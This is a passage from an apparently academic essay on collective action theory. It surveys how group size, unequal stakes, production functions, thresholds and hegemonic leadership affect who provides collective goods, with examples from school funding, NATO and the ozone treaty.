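If the members divide the prize, each person in the larger group has only a quarter as much to win, so each puts in less effort. But when each extra hour is much harder to give than the last, forty people giving a few hours each can do more than ten people giving many. In the bottom row of the middle column, each member of the larger group works about 40% as much as a member of the smaller one, and the larger group does about 1.6 times as much in total. Esteban and Ray proved that larger groups are more likely to win whenever the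 marginal cost rises more than in proportion to effort, even if the prize is entirely private.

Costs probably do rise like this when people contribute time, since a day has only 24 hours. They may not when people contribute money they can easily borrow. Esteban and Ray therefore expect lobbies of poorer people, who rely more on time, to be large, and those of richer people to be small. Even if a large group is more likely to win, each member can still expect less than a member of a small group if they have to divide the prize.

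This result counts against the small-numbers view, but it does not support the unequal-members view, because it concerns groups whose members are all alike. Each extra hour a member contributes is a greater burden than the last, which is even a reason not to depend on one dominant member.

### When a large stake is not enough

Oliver and Marwell allow an exception to their claim that size helps when the cost is fixed. If the good costs more than anyone in the group is willing or able to pay, the number of members makes no difference. They call this case "extreme (but common)", which is a considerable concession. Suppose the good that cost 45 now costs 80. The member who values it at 55 would lose 25 by paying alone, and needs six of the small members to contribute. The efficacious subgroup therefore has seven members, the same number as in the group whose largest member values the good at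 only 20. If the good is expensive enough, a group with a dominant member may need as many contributors as a group without one.

The members who want the good most may be unable to pay for it. People with emphysema have more reason than others to want clean air, but that does not make them richer. Oliver and colleagues note that collective action is much more likely when the most interested members also have the most resources, and that many writers have blamed the opposite pattern for the difficulty of organising poor people.

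Olson's case for inequality also assumes that one member's contribution can replace another's. This is reasonable for money spent on lobbying, but less so for an irrigation network, where one farmer's clean channel is of little use if the others are blocked. In *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007) studied projects whose members differ only in their share of the output. They measured how easily one member's effort can replace another's by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if efforts are useless without each other and infinite if they are interchangeable. When this elasticity is two or lower, equal shares give the members the largest total gain after accounting for their effort. A dominant member helps most when it can do the others' work for them. A cut in CFCs protects the ozone layer equally wherever it happens, but a state can directly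 cut only the CFCs it controls.

Inequality can also mean that members want different things. Oliver and Marwell count as group members only those who would benefit from the good, which excludes opponents by definition. But the same measure often helps some people and harms others. The industrialist's tax change was a collective good for those who would pay less tax, but a loss to the Treasury and so to other taxpayers. Hardin argued that politics tends to produce goods that mainly benefit wealthier people, as we would expect if those who can pay for a good also choose which one to pursue. A company that makes CFCs has an interest in an intact ozone layer but also in selling the chemicals that damage it, so we cannot tell from its size alone whether it will support or oppose a treaty.

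## The critical-mass view: how early contributors change what others do

The size of Hardin's efficacious subgroup shows how few members could provide a good between them, but not what the rest will do once those few have started. The others might hold back because someone is already doing the work, or join in because the effort now has a chance of succeeding. Oliver and colleagues argued that both happen, and that the outcome depends largely on the production function, which is the relation between total contributions and the amount of the good, or the chance of getting it. They used "critical mass" to mean the small set of highly interested or resourceful members who contribute first and heavily. Activists had already borrowed the term from the physics of nuclear explosions and used it loosely.

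### A school, a lawyer and 1,000 homes

Olson's members mostly decide in isolation, but Oliver and colleagues assumed that members take turns and that each knows how much the others have already given. In their example, the owners of 1,000 homes learn that the local school is going to close, which would lower the value of each home by an average of $20,000, or $20 million in all. If the owners raise $100,000 for a lawyer to go to court, they are certain to save the school, and if they raise less, their chance of saving it is smaller.

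An owner who starts the fund with r dollars can expect a net gain of:

N(r) = V·P(r) − k·r

Here V is what the school is worth to that owner, P(r) is the chance of saving it with r dollars, and k is the cost of contributing one unit, which is simply $1 per dollar. The next dollar is worth giving if it adds more to the expected benefit than it costs:

P′(r) > k ÷ V

P′(r) is the slope of the production function, or how much the next dollar adds to the chance of success. The slope depends on how much is already in the fund, so one owner's gift can change the next owner's calculation.

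An owner with $20,000 at stake will give a dollar only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.005 percentage points (1 ÷ 20,000). If all 100,000 dollars had the same effect, each would add 0.001 percentage points and return 20 cents to the owner who gave it. Nobody would give anything, although the owners as a group would gain $20 million by giving $100,000.

Suppose a developer owns 50 of the homes and so has $1 million at stake. Each dollar contributed returns $10 to the developer. It will pay the whole $100,000 if it has to, and still come out $900,000 ahead, so this is a privileged group in Olson's sense. But with a constant slope, no member's decision depends on what the others have done. The developer would give as much as it could and the other owners would give nothing, regardless of the order in which they decided.

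Oliver and colleagues thought constant slopes were uncommon in collective action, and concentrated on slopes that change. A decelerating production function is one in which each contribution adds less than the last. In an accelerating one, each adds more. Their simulations used pairs of curves with the same steps in opposite order. In the steepest decelerating curve, the first $10,000 buys a 90% chance of success and the second adds only 2 percentage points. The table divides the remaining 8 points evenly, for simplicity:

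| Money added to the fund | Added chance, decelerating | Added chance, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 90 points | 1 point |
| Second $10,000 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Each of the next six | 1 point | 1 point |
| Ninth $10,000 | 1 point | 2 points |
| Tenth $10,000 | 1 point | 90 points |

The neighbourhood might face the decelerating curve if the school board has long relied on its support, since a lawyer's first letter could be enough to change the board's mind. A neighbourhood with no political influence is more likely to face the accelerating curve, because the board can ignore it until the case reaches court.

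### When early contributions replace later ones

Suppose the production function is decelerating, and each ordinary owner has $20,000 at stake and $2,000 to spend. A gift of $2,000 towards the first $10,000 adds 18 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $3,600 to the giver. Any five owners will therefore pay the first $10,000 between them. After that, another $2,000 would add only 0.4 percentage points, worth $80 to the giver, so the other owners give nothing.

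If the developer decides first, it pays the first $10,000 and also the second, which is worth $20,000 to it. It stops there because a third $10,000 would be worth only $10,000 to it. The ordinary owners give nothing, although five of them would have paid if the developer had not. The developer's $20,000 therefore makes the fund only $10,000 larger than it would have been without the developer, and raises the chance of saving the school from 90% to 92%. An observer who saw the developer pay the entire bill could easily overestimate how much difference it made.

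A decelerating good often has many more willing contributors than it needs. Oliver and colleagues calculated what would happen if the 1,000 owners' stakes varied around $20,000 with a standard deviation of $27,000. About 630 owners would be willing to help pay the first $10,000, and with $2,000 each to give, they could offer $1.26 million. None would help pay the second $10,000. Each of the 630 might wait for someone else to pay, but Oliver and colleagues expected somebody to act, as in a power cut. They cite a finding that active members of neighbourhood organisations are less likely than token members to believe their neighbours would act, which makes sense if people contribute because they expect nobody else to.

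The order in which people contribute can also matter. Suppose the first $10,000 adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success and the second $10,000 adds 20. Two owners, one with $30,000 at stake and the other with $100,000, can each give $10,000.

| Who decides first | First owner's decision | Second owner's decision | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with $30,000 at stake | Gives (worth $15,000) | Gives (worth $20,000) | 70% |
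| Owner with $100,000 at stake | Gives (worth $50,000) | Refuses (worth $6,000) | 50% |

Oliver and colleagues called this an order effect. Contributions to a decelerating good are highest when the least interested members give first, because only the most interested will still find it worthwhile to give later. In their simulations, total contributions were up to 20–30% lower when the most interested gave first. Unfortunately, we would expect the most interested to go first. The owner with $100,000 at stake would be $20,000 better off if the smaller owner went first, but the smaller owner has $4,000 to gain by waiting and can guess that the larger owner will act anyway. A donor who offers to match small gifts is trying to reverse this order.

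The order matters here because the larger owner has only $10,000 to give. If it had $20,000, the fund would reach $20,000 in either order, but the larger owner would make both gifts itself if it went first. A dominant actor with plenty of money may therefore change who pays without greatly changing how much of the good the group gets.

### When early contributions bring others in

If the production function is accelerating, 1,000 owners with equal stakes will do nothing, because the first $2,000 adds 0.2 points to the chance of success, which is worth only $40 to the person who gives it. The last $10,000 would be a bargain, but only once the fund held $90,000. Oliver and colleagues expected most groups of this kind to produce "a lot of nothing going on".

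Now suppose that the developer can raise $90,000 but no more. This buys a 10% chance of success, worth $100,000 to the developer, so it is just worth paying. Five ordinary owners will then pay the last $10,000, because each gift of $2,000 adds 18 percentage points to the chance of success. The school stays open, and the developer comes out $910,000 ahead. The developer's money gives the other owners a reason to contribute, whereas it removed that reason when the production function was decelerating.

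The developer brings in other owners only because it stops contributing before the fund is full. If it had $100,000 and ignored what others might do, it would pay for everything, and the others would free ride, as in Olson's account. A dominant actor is most likely to start a wider effort if it can cover the start-up costs but cannot finish the job, or if it deliberately leaves the last part to others.

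Resources matter more when the production function is accelerating. An owner with $500,000 at stake but only $50,000 to spend gives nothing, because spending it would add just 5 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $25,000. An owner with $200,000 at stake and $100,000 to spend can guarantee success, for a net gain of $100,000. In Oliver and colleagues' simulations, a richer member often contributed while a poorer but more interested one did not. For decelerating goods, the division of resources affected the average total contribution only if it was related to interest. Total contributions were two to three times as high when the most interested members also had the most resources.

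A group without a rich member may still get started. In another of Oliver and colleagues' examples, with a gentler accelerating curve, an owner called Jones has $30,000 at stake and could give $10,000. This would add 1.56 points, worth $468 to Jones, who would lose $9,532 if no one else gave. But if the gift led others to supply the remaining $90,000, Jones would gain $20,000. Oliver and colleagues called this effect on other people's contributions "indirect production". The effect is a reason to go first only when the production function is accelerating, and Jones has to guess correctly how the others will respond.

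An all-or-none contract can remove much of the guesswork. Each owner promises a certain amount, and all of them get their money back if anyone fails to pay. Without a contract, Jones would need a stake of more than $641,026 to justify giving $10,000. With a contract in which the promises total $100,000, any stake above $10,000 is enough. A treaty that takes effect only after enough states ratify it, as the Montreal Protocol did, gives its members similar protection against acting alone.

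Many collective goods have an S-shaped production function, in which contributions bring increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. Oliver and colleagues expected the most interested members to contribute first and the less interested to join during the steep middle part. Contributions would then stop before the group had produced as much of the good as it could, because the most interested members had already used up their resources. A large early contributor might therefore be needed to start the effort but do little to help complete it.

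### Chicken and assurance games

Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, showed that changing the production function can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. Consider two states that can each make one cut in pollution at a cost of 10. Two cuts are worth 12 to each state, but the value of a single cut varies:

| Net result for this state | One cut is worth 6 | One cut is worth 11 | One cut is worth 1 |
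|---|---|---|---|
| Both states cut | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only this state cuts | −4 | 1 | −9 |
| Only the other state cuts | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Neither state cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance |

If one cut is worth 11, the production function is decelerating and the states are playing chicken. Each would cut if it knew the other would not, but would much rather the other did it. They have to settle who will cut, and both may hold out.

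If one cut is worth 1, the production function is accelerating and the states are in an assurance game. Each does best if both cut, but a state that cuts alone loses 9. If they have to decide at the same time, a state should cut only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will. So both may hold back even though neither wants to free ride. Heckathorn compares this to a union whose members stay away because they expect few others to take part, which makes the expectation come true.

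Suppose instead that one state cuts first and the other can see it. In the assurance game, leading by example works. The second state also cuts, because it gets 2 by cutting and 1 by holding back, so both states end up with 2. In chicken, leading by example backfires. The second state holds back, because it gets 11 by doing so and only 2 by cutting, and the first state is left with 1.

Heckathorn calls a game "privileged" when each member does better by contributing, regardless of what the other does. The two states would be in such a game if the first and second cuts were worth 12 each. Olson's definition of a privileged group is broader and includes the two states playing chicken, since either would gain 1 by cutting alone. A group that is privileged in Olson's sense can therefore still have a serious dispute over who should contribute.

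### When contributions do not add up

So far, the level of the good has depended on the total that members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can instead depend on the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good).

A sea wall around a low-lying island is a weakest-link good if each landowner maintains one stretch, because the water comes in at the lowest point. A large landowner who builds a five-metre wall gains nothing from the extra height if a neighbour's wall is only two metres high, and would do better to help pay for the neighbour's wall. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because everyone can use the best one and the others may add little. One well-funded laboratory could then provide the good for everyone, and smaller laboratories would have little reason to compete.

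Each landowner has a reason to match the lowest wall, because a lower one would let in more water on everyone, including themselves. With a best-shot good, a member can stop contributing without any loss if somebody else contributes more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore predicted that free riding would be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods. In their experiments, where people made their choices in turn, the results strongly supported this prediction.

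Protecting the ozone layer falls between a weakest-link good and a best-shot good, because cuts in CFCs add up across countries. A large state can make more progress alone than it could with a weakest-link good, but unlike with a best-shot good, other states' emissions still matter.

### Thresholds and bandwagons

The developer's $90,000 brings in the other owners because it raises the fund to a point where they are willing to give. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, had already studied this kind of process without specifying a production function. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person joins. Thresholds can vary because some people gain more from acting or have less to fear from it.

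In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. These two bring in the next, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Changing one person's threshold by 1 therefore reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

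This makes it risky to infer what people want from what they do. If crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city with an even spread of thresholds, about 37% would have nobody to start a riot. Another 14% would have one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half the crowds would therefore have at most one rioter, although the city's average willingness to riot had not changed.

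Granovetter found an even sharper effect when thresholds followed a normal distribution with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it. Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, argued that it was a critical mass effect. More variation produces more people who will act without waiting for anyone, until there are enough of them to start bringing in the rest. Oliver estimates that these people make up almost 5% of the crowd at that point, but in a normal distribution with these values only about 2% of thresholds are at or below zero. With either figure, a few unusual members can matter more than the group's average, and none of them has to be dominant.

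Thresholds of this kind describe an accelerating process, in which people become more willing to act as others join, but not a decelerating one, in which people who would have contributed hold back because others have already done enough.

A group may also be able to start without a committed first mover. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes acted before enough others had joined, or failed to act once enough had. These mistakes happened about 3% of the time on average. They drew 100 random crowds of 100 people, using the standard deviation of thresholds at which Granovetter's result had jumped. When people always followed their thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds reached almost full participation and the rest failed. With occasional mistakes, participation approached 100% within about 25 rounds, because somebody who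 acted too early could fill a gap in the thresholds.

Small groups benefited much less. In groups of ten, the outcome was still highly unpredictable after 100 rounds, because the gaps between thresholds were larger and there were fewer people who might close them by chance. A mass movement may therefore be able to rely on someone starting it by accident, but a handful of large states or firms probably cannot.

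### Reaching the largest contributors

A critical mass often needs an organiser to bring it together. Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988), in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, studied how an organiser's connections affect their ability to do this. They imagined 400 city employees who live outside the city and want an exemption from a new rule requiring them to live in it. An organiser can recruit only people they know and pays a fixed cost for each recruit. The recruits then make an all-or-none contract. Marwell and colleagues simulated 2,794 groups with different organising costs, degrees of inequality and patterns of connections.

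Groups did better when their members had more connections, as most sociologists would expect. But Marwell and colleagues were surprised to find that concentrating the same number of connections in fewer people also helped. Someone who knows many colleagues is more likely to know the few who can give the most, and can ask them first. Inequality also reduced the harm from high organising costs, because an organiser who finds large contributors needs fewer recruits.

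The design of the simulations probably made concentration look more useful than it usually is. The average employee could supply only 6% of what the campaign needed to be certain of success, so it would take 17 average contributors, but in most groups a typical employee could approach no more than ten colleagues. This made someone with far more connections than usual especially valuable. Marwell and colleagues also counted only the best contract that any of the 400 could arrange. In a real group, the best-connected person might be incompetent or uninterested, and in a highly centralised network nobody else could take over.

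The organisers in this model spend their resources on recruiting and do not contribute directly to the good. A group may therefore depend on a member who is central but not large, and a dominant actor with few connections may be a poor substitute.

### What the models leave out

The models assume that members are well informed. Oliver and colleagues assumed that everyone knows the production function and how much others have given. In Marwell and colleagues' model, organisers even know in advance what each person will agree to, so they never start a campaign that fails. With less information, people may not notice a contribution that would otherwise prompt them to give, and they may free ride on an effort that is about to collapse.

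The sociologist Michael Macy developed models in which members need much less information. They repeat actions that have worked out well and try something else when they are unhappy with the results. As Oliver describes it, a group that is badly off may keep experimenting until enough people happen to contribute at once. It then tends to divide into permanent contributors and permanent free riders. The contributors do less well than the free riders but better than before, so they keep contributing. Some members can therefore end up contributing while others free ride, even if they did not start with a larger stake.

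Like the argument about group size, these models leave out opponents of the good. If the developer would profit from closing the school, its $90,000 might pay for a lawyer on the other side. A large contribution could also provoke opponents who would otherwise have done nothing.

The strongest conclusions come from mathematics and simulation, which can show that a process is possible but not how often it happens. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell looked at 223 articles that cited their work. Only 19 summarised it in detail or built on it, and 13 of those presented further formal models. They accepted that the theory lacked detailed empirical support. They still believed that small groups are often at the centre of collective action, but thought it an open question whether early participants motivate later ones as the theory described. There was also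 little evidence for their idea of contracts. People seemed more often to respond to signals from others, or to consider how their own actions might influence others.

One of the few comparisons with real events suggests that the most committed members may not be the best people to start a movement. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied demonstrations in Leipzig, in East Germany, using data on their size and timing and on people's opinions. She argued that protest grew faster when moderates took part early. This is plausible if people use a protest to judge how widespread discontent is, because they learn less from seeing extremists, whom they expect to turn up anyway. Oliver and Marwell point out that Lohmann used her model to interpret the data and did not test it directly. Her argument is still a reason to doubt that the member with the largest stake is always the most persuasive.

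Oliver and Marwell also warn that small changes in a model can reverse its results. In their model, rich members with a moderate interest could give part of what they had, and unequal resources generally helped. In other researchers' models, members had to give everything or nothing, and unequal resources often did harm because rich members with little interest gave nothing.

They concluded that "there are no general principles of collective action". The effect of group size or inequality depends on the type of action, so we have to specify the type first. This makes the theory more realistic, but also easier to fit to any outcome. If one large member contributes and the rest do nothing, we can call the production function decelerating, and if others follow, we can call it accelerating. To test the theory, we would need evidence about the production function that does not depend on who contributed,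 and we would need to know what the others would have done if the large member had not contributed.

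## The dominant-state view: hegemonic stability theory and its critics

A government can tax its citizens to pay for a collective good, but no government has that authority over states. Theorists of international politics therefore asked whether one very powerful state, a hegemon, could provide such goods, either by paying for them itself or by making others pay. The idea began with Olson's privileged group, in which one member gains enough from a collective good to provide some of it alone.

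### Who pays for an alliance

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied Olson's model to NATO. If NATO deters an attack, all its members are safer, including those that spend little on defence.

They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each unit of defence costs 24. Big Atlantis values successive units at 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and Little Atlantis values each at half as much. Without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy three units and Little Atlantis one. As allies, both benefit from whatever either buys. Once Big Atlantis has three units, a fourth is worth only 10 to Little Atlantis, which therefore spends nothing. Big Atlantis receives two thirds of the benefit and pays the whole cost. Neither ally will buy the fourth unit, although it would be worth 30 to them together.

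If this is right, allies with larger economies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser compared 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States, with the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its gross national product, while Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the percentage spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation was statistically significant, and differences in income per person did not explain it.

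The result depends heavily on two countries. The correlation falls to about 0.36 without the United States, too weak to be significant among 13 countries, and rises to about 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest percentage, 7.7%, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser expected such private purposes to make burdens less lopsided. They also concluded that distrust among allies could make an alliance's forces larger, because members would arm partly against one another.

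NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots provide better evidence for their explanation. Members split the cost of these by agreed percentages, so each paid part of every addition. If the two Atlantises did the same, Big Atlantis might pay 16 and Little Atlantis 8 for the fourth unit, and both would gain. In 1960 the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and did 74% of their military spending, but it paid only 37% of the cost of the shared facilities. But the facilities were all in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries, so European members also had private reasons to pay.

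Later tests have given less support to the claim about size. Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-riding in alliances*, estimated how the smaller NATO allies responded to growth in American and Soviet military spending between 1956 and 1988. The vast majority were free riding, but the larger of these allies did so as much as the smallest. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's GDP free ride. The United States carried an unusually large part of NATO's burden, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a general rule about large and small allies.

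### Kindleberger's stabiliser

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the classic argument for a single leader in his 1973 book on the Great Depression. He thought the depression was so long and deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, quote his conclusion that there has to be "a stabilizer—one stabilizer".

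The collective good in this case is a stable and open world economy. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) lists what Kindleberger thought it required, including open trade, a common international money, steady exchange rates and proper action in a crisis. All trading countries benefit from these, but a country that lends to others in a panic or keeps its market open during a slump bears much of the cost itself.

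It is less obvious why there should be only one stabiliser. The best case for this comes from financial crises, when help has to arrive quickly because a panic can do lasting damage while governments decide who should stop it. If several countries could lend, each may wait for another to do it, as the willing users of the BITNET connection might. A country has no reason to wait if it knows nobody else will lend.

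Kindleberger's argument is about responsibility as much as power, and he disliked the word "hegemony", according to *Influence and Hegemony* (2017). The article also argues that many states now share the functions he assigned to a leader, and that their contributions do not necessarily match their power.

Political scientists broadened Kindleberger's argument into hegemonic stability theory. The political scientist Robert Keohane summarised it as the claim that a single dominant power creates order and that cooperation then depends on that power remaining dominant. Its proponents generalised from two periods of unusually open trade, under British dominance in the late 1800s and American dominance in the mid-1900s. Stone and colleagues say that later tests on trade had mixed results and that there is little evidence for the theory overall.

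### Benevolent and coercive leaders

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) pointed out that writers had combined two different theories. In the benevolent version, the leader provides the good and others free ride. In the coercive version, the leader makes the others pay.

Suppose three states can buy up to four units of a collective good. Each unit is worth 90 to the leader and 15 to each of the other two states, for a total of 120. The first two units cost 84 each and the last two cost 102 each, so the group does best by buying all four.

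| | Units bought | Leader's net gain | Net gain of each other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pays for everything | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Leader makes all three pay in proportion to their benefit | 4 | 81 | 13.5 |
| Leader makes each of the others pay 70 | 4 | 128 | −10 |

A "benevolent" leader does not have to be generous. It buys two units because it gains 6 from each, but not a third, which would cost it 102 and be worth only 90 to it. The free riders do better than the leader. A coercive leader is more like a government that collects taxes. The group gets more of the good, but the other states gain less than they would by free riding, and a harsh leader can leave them worse off than they would be without the good. The table omits the cost of enforcement, which would reduce the leader's gain.

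The benevolent version predicts that the leader will contribute a disproportionate share, while the coercive version predicts that the others will contribute more than they would have chosen to. To tell the two apart, we need to know why the others contributed as well as how much. Threats from the leader, followed by reluctant compliance and evasion wherever the leader was not watching, would point to coercion. Signs of benevolence would be that the others did less as the leader did more, or that the leader paid them to take part.

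Coercion also requires a credible threat. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could get its way by threatening to withdraw its own contribution, because it would lose the most by carrying out the threat, as Olson had argued of large members generally. Expelling a small ally would not help either if that ally then fell to the common enemy. A coercive leader therefore needs to threaten something other than withholding the good, such as closing its market to states that refuse to contribute.

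### Snidal's case against needing a leader

Snidal argued that both versions rest on two assumptions: that the good is public, and that states cannot provide it by acting together.

The first assumption is doubtful for trade, which was the theory's main subject. The political scientist John Conybeare objected that a country can put tariffs or quotas on one country's goods and not on another's, so it can exclude countries that do not cooperate. Hausken and Plümper reply that exclusion requires costly monitoring and enforcement, and that without them open trade comes close to a collective good. The ozone layer fits the assumption much better because it protects every state.

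The second assumption matters more for ozone. If a few large states would gain by providing the good together, they form what Hardin called an efficacious subgroup, and none of them has to be dominant. Snidal used simple formal models to show that a leader's decline could even improve the outcome.

This could happen to the three states in the example. Suppose the leader declines and the others grow until each state values a unit at 40, so the total is still 120. No state will now pay 84 for a unit alone, and two states that bought one together would lose a combined 4. But if all three split the cost of four units equally, each gains 36.

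| | Former leader's net gain | Net gain of each other state | Group's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline, leader pays for everything | 12 | 30 | 72 |
| After the decline, all three cooperate | 36 | 36 | 108 |
| After the decline, they fail to agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the decline, the smaller states could safely hold back because they knew the leader would buy two units anyway. Afterwards, each state knows that the other two would lose by continuing without it. No state can free ride any longer, so each has a reason to contribute. The group gets more of the good and divides the gains more evenly.

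A dominant state guaranteed two units, but the last row shows that equal states get nothing unless they reach an agreement. Snidal's argument shows only that cooperation can survive a leader's decline. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, supported this conclusion but called Snidal's defence of it ill-founded and offered a different model.

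### Institutions that outlast the leader

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) offered another reason why cooperation might continue. He accepted that a dominant state can make it easier to set up international institutions, such as the rules and meetings through which governments manage trade. Once these institutions exist, they help states learn what others are doing, settle disputes and agree on what counts as cheating. States that expect to deal with one another for many years may therefore keep cooperating without a leader to enforce the rules.

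Suppose the three equal states need the good every year. If one stops paying, the others cover its share until they can agree on a response, then stop paying for good. The defaulter gains 160 a year instead of 36 until the others stop, and nothing afterwards. If the others take two years to respond, a state will keep paying only if it values next year's gain at about 88% or more of the same gain today. If an institution shortens the delay to one year, 78% is enough, even if the institution punishes no one itself.

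Keohane's argument is more convincing about keeping cooperation going than about starting it. Setting up an institution is itself a collective good, and in his account a hegemon often provides it. His argument weakens the claim that a leader must stay dominant, but leaves open whether the group needed one at the beginning. A small group might also take over the leader's role. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (Bailin 2001) argues that a group of great powers did so in the mid-1970s, when the United States stopped acting as the sole hegemon.

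### Why a few states may fail to replace a leader

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought critics of the theory had overstated their case. Small groups face real obstacles to cooperation, and two of the most important are strategic interdependence and unequal information.

Strategic interdependence means that each state's best choice depends on what the others do. In the three-state example, when the leader has declined only a little, it values a unit at 80 and each of the others values it at 20. The leader will no longer pay 84 alone, but it could gain by sharing the cost with one partner, since a unit is worth 100 to the two of them together. They would buy two units, and the third state would get benefits of 40 for nothing. If all three bought four units and paid in proportion to their benefit, each smaller state would gain only 18. Each smaller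 state would therefore prefer that the other become the leader's partner, and if both wait for the other to do so, the group gets nothing.

A dominant state's decline can therefore make cooperation harder at first and easier later. Hausken and Plümper find a similar difficulty in their model of joint leadership, where several combinations of leaders can be stable but the states disagree about which of them should pay.

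The example also assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. In practice, a state can understate its interest in the hope of contributing less, and the others may not be able to tell. Gowa thought hegemonic theory was useful because it gave weight to such barriers, but that its worst flaw was neglecting the politics of trade among states with no government above them. For example, a government may refuse a profitable agreement if it fears that the profits will strengthen a rival's army.

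This is good support for the claim that a leader can help a group, but weaker support for the claim that a group needs one, because bargaining problems make failure more likely but not certain.

### How a leader's size affects an agreement

Stone and colleagues asked what kind of agreement a leader of a given size would produce. In their model, states decide repeatedly whether to contribute. The leading state chooses which states to include and demands the same level of effort, a, from each of them. A state of size w adds wa^b to the good at a cost of a^c, where b is less than 1 and c is more than 1. All states receive the total amount of the good, Q, so a contributor's payoff in each round is:

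Q − a^c

In this model, the same effort achieves more in a larger state, but no state would gain by contributing alone, so there is never a privileged group, as there can be in Olson's model. Cooperation depends on the threat that everyone will stop contributing for several rounds if a member defaults.

This works only if two conditions hold. First, each member must prefer contributing over free riding for one round and then being punished. Small states find this hardest, because contributing is as burdensome for them as for anyone but adds little to the good. The more the leader demands, the larger a state must be to join, so agreements that require a lot tend to have few members. Second, the leader must prefer to stop contributing for a while rather than carry on without the defaulter. The threat to stop is least credible against a small state whose contribution the leader would hardly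 miss.

Stone and colleagues then simulated thousands of sets of states in which the leader's size varied from 0.65 to 1, while the others had a combined size of 2. The table gives averages for the two extremes, one with many small states and the other with fewer but larger states:

| | Leader of size 0.65 | Leader of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Many small states: effort demanded | 1.80 | 2.86 |
| Many small states: combined size of those that join | 0.88 | 0.64 |
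| Fewer states: effort demanded | 5.04 | 7.40 |
| Fewer states: combined size of those that join | 1.25 | 1.09 |

A larger leader demands more and gets fewer followers, which contradicts the usual claim that dominance leads to broad cooperation. But a narrower agreement does not necessarily provide less of the good. If we put these averages into the model's formula, the total rises by more than half in both cases, partly because the leader is larger.

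The leader may also try to prevent free riding by restricting the benefits to contributors. Larger leaders in the model are more inclined to do this if exclusion is cheap. When it is too expensive, they are more willing to pay for institutions that detect defaults sooner. They do so because small states know that a large leader will be reluctant to stop contributing, which puts it at a disadvantage. Stone and colleagues give the example of foreign aid. The United States provided it almost alone in the early Cold War, and could credibly make its aid conditional on contributions from its allies only once their economies had grown.

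The trade-off between breadth and depth requires some limit on how far the leader can adjust its demands to each country, though not exactly equal effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader could set the best quota for each country, every state would take part. They give a ban on CFC production as an example of a uniform rule, but the ozone treaty gave developing countries later deadlines and financial help. An agreement with terms like these can be broader than their model suggests.

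### What to look for

A large contribution from the largest state fits all of these accounts, so we have to look at how the other states behaved:

| | One state provides | One state compels | A few states cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the leader | Others pay more than they would choose to | Several states pay substantial shares |
| What others do when the leader does more | Nothing, or less than before | More, if the leader can punish them | More, if they expect their partners to do so too |
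| What happens if the leader loses interest | The group gets much less of the good | Others stop once the threat disappears | The rest continue if they can still gain without it |

Timing can help to tell the columns apart. If a state restricted its pollution before the leader asked it to, the leader's threats cannot explain that decision. If several states offered to go further than the leader wanted, they would be hard to describe as free riders or reluctant followers.

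It is hardest to distinguish a coercive leader from a group of partners who punish one another, because in both cases states may contribute to avoid a penalty. But a coercive leader can break the rules without much fear of the others, while even the largest partner risks losing the others' contributions if it does so.

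## Do members with a large stake provide the good? Evidence from experiments

We rarely know what a state or firm would have gained by paying for a collective good alone. In a laboratory, researchers set what each player gains, so they can create a group in which one member would profit from contributing even if nobody else did. They can then see whether that member contributes and whether the others follow or free ride.

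### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the linear public goods game. Each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player. A token in the fund pays a fixed amount, the marginal return, to every member, including those who gave nothing. If players start with 20 tokens, one who contributes c and has a marginal return of m earns:

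20 − c + m × (total contributions of the group)

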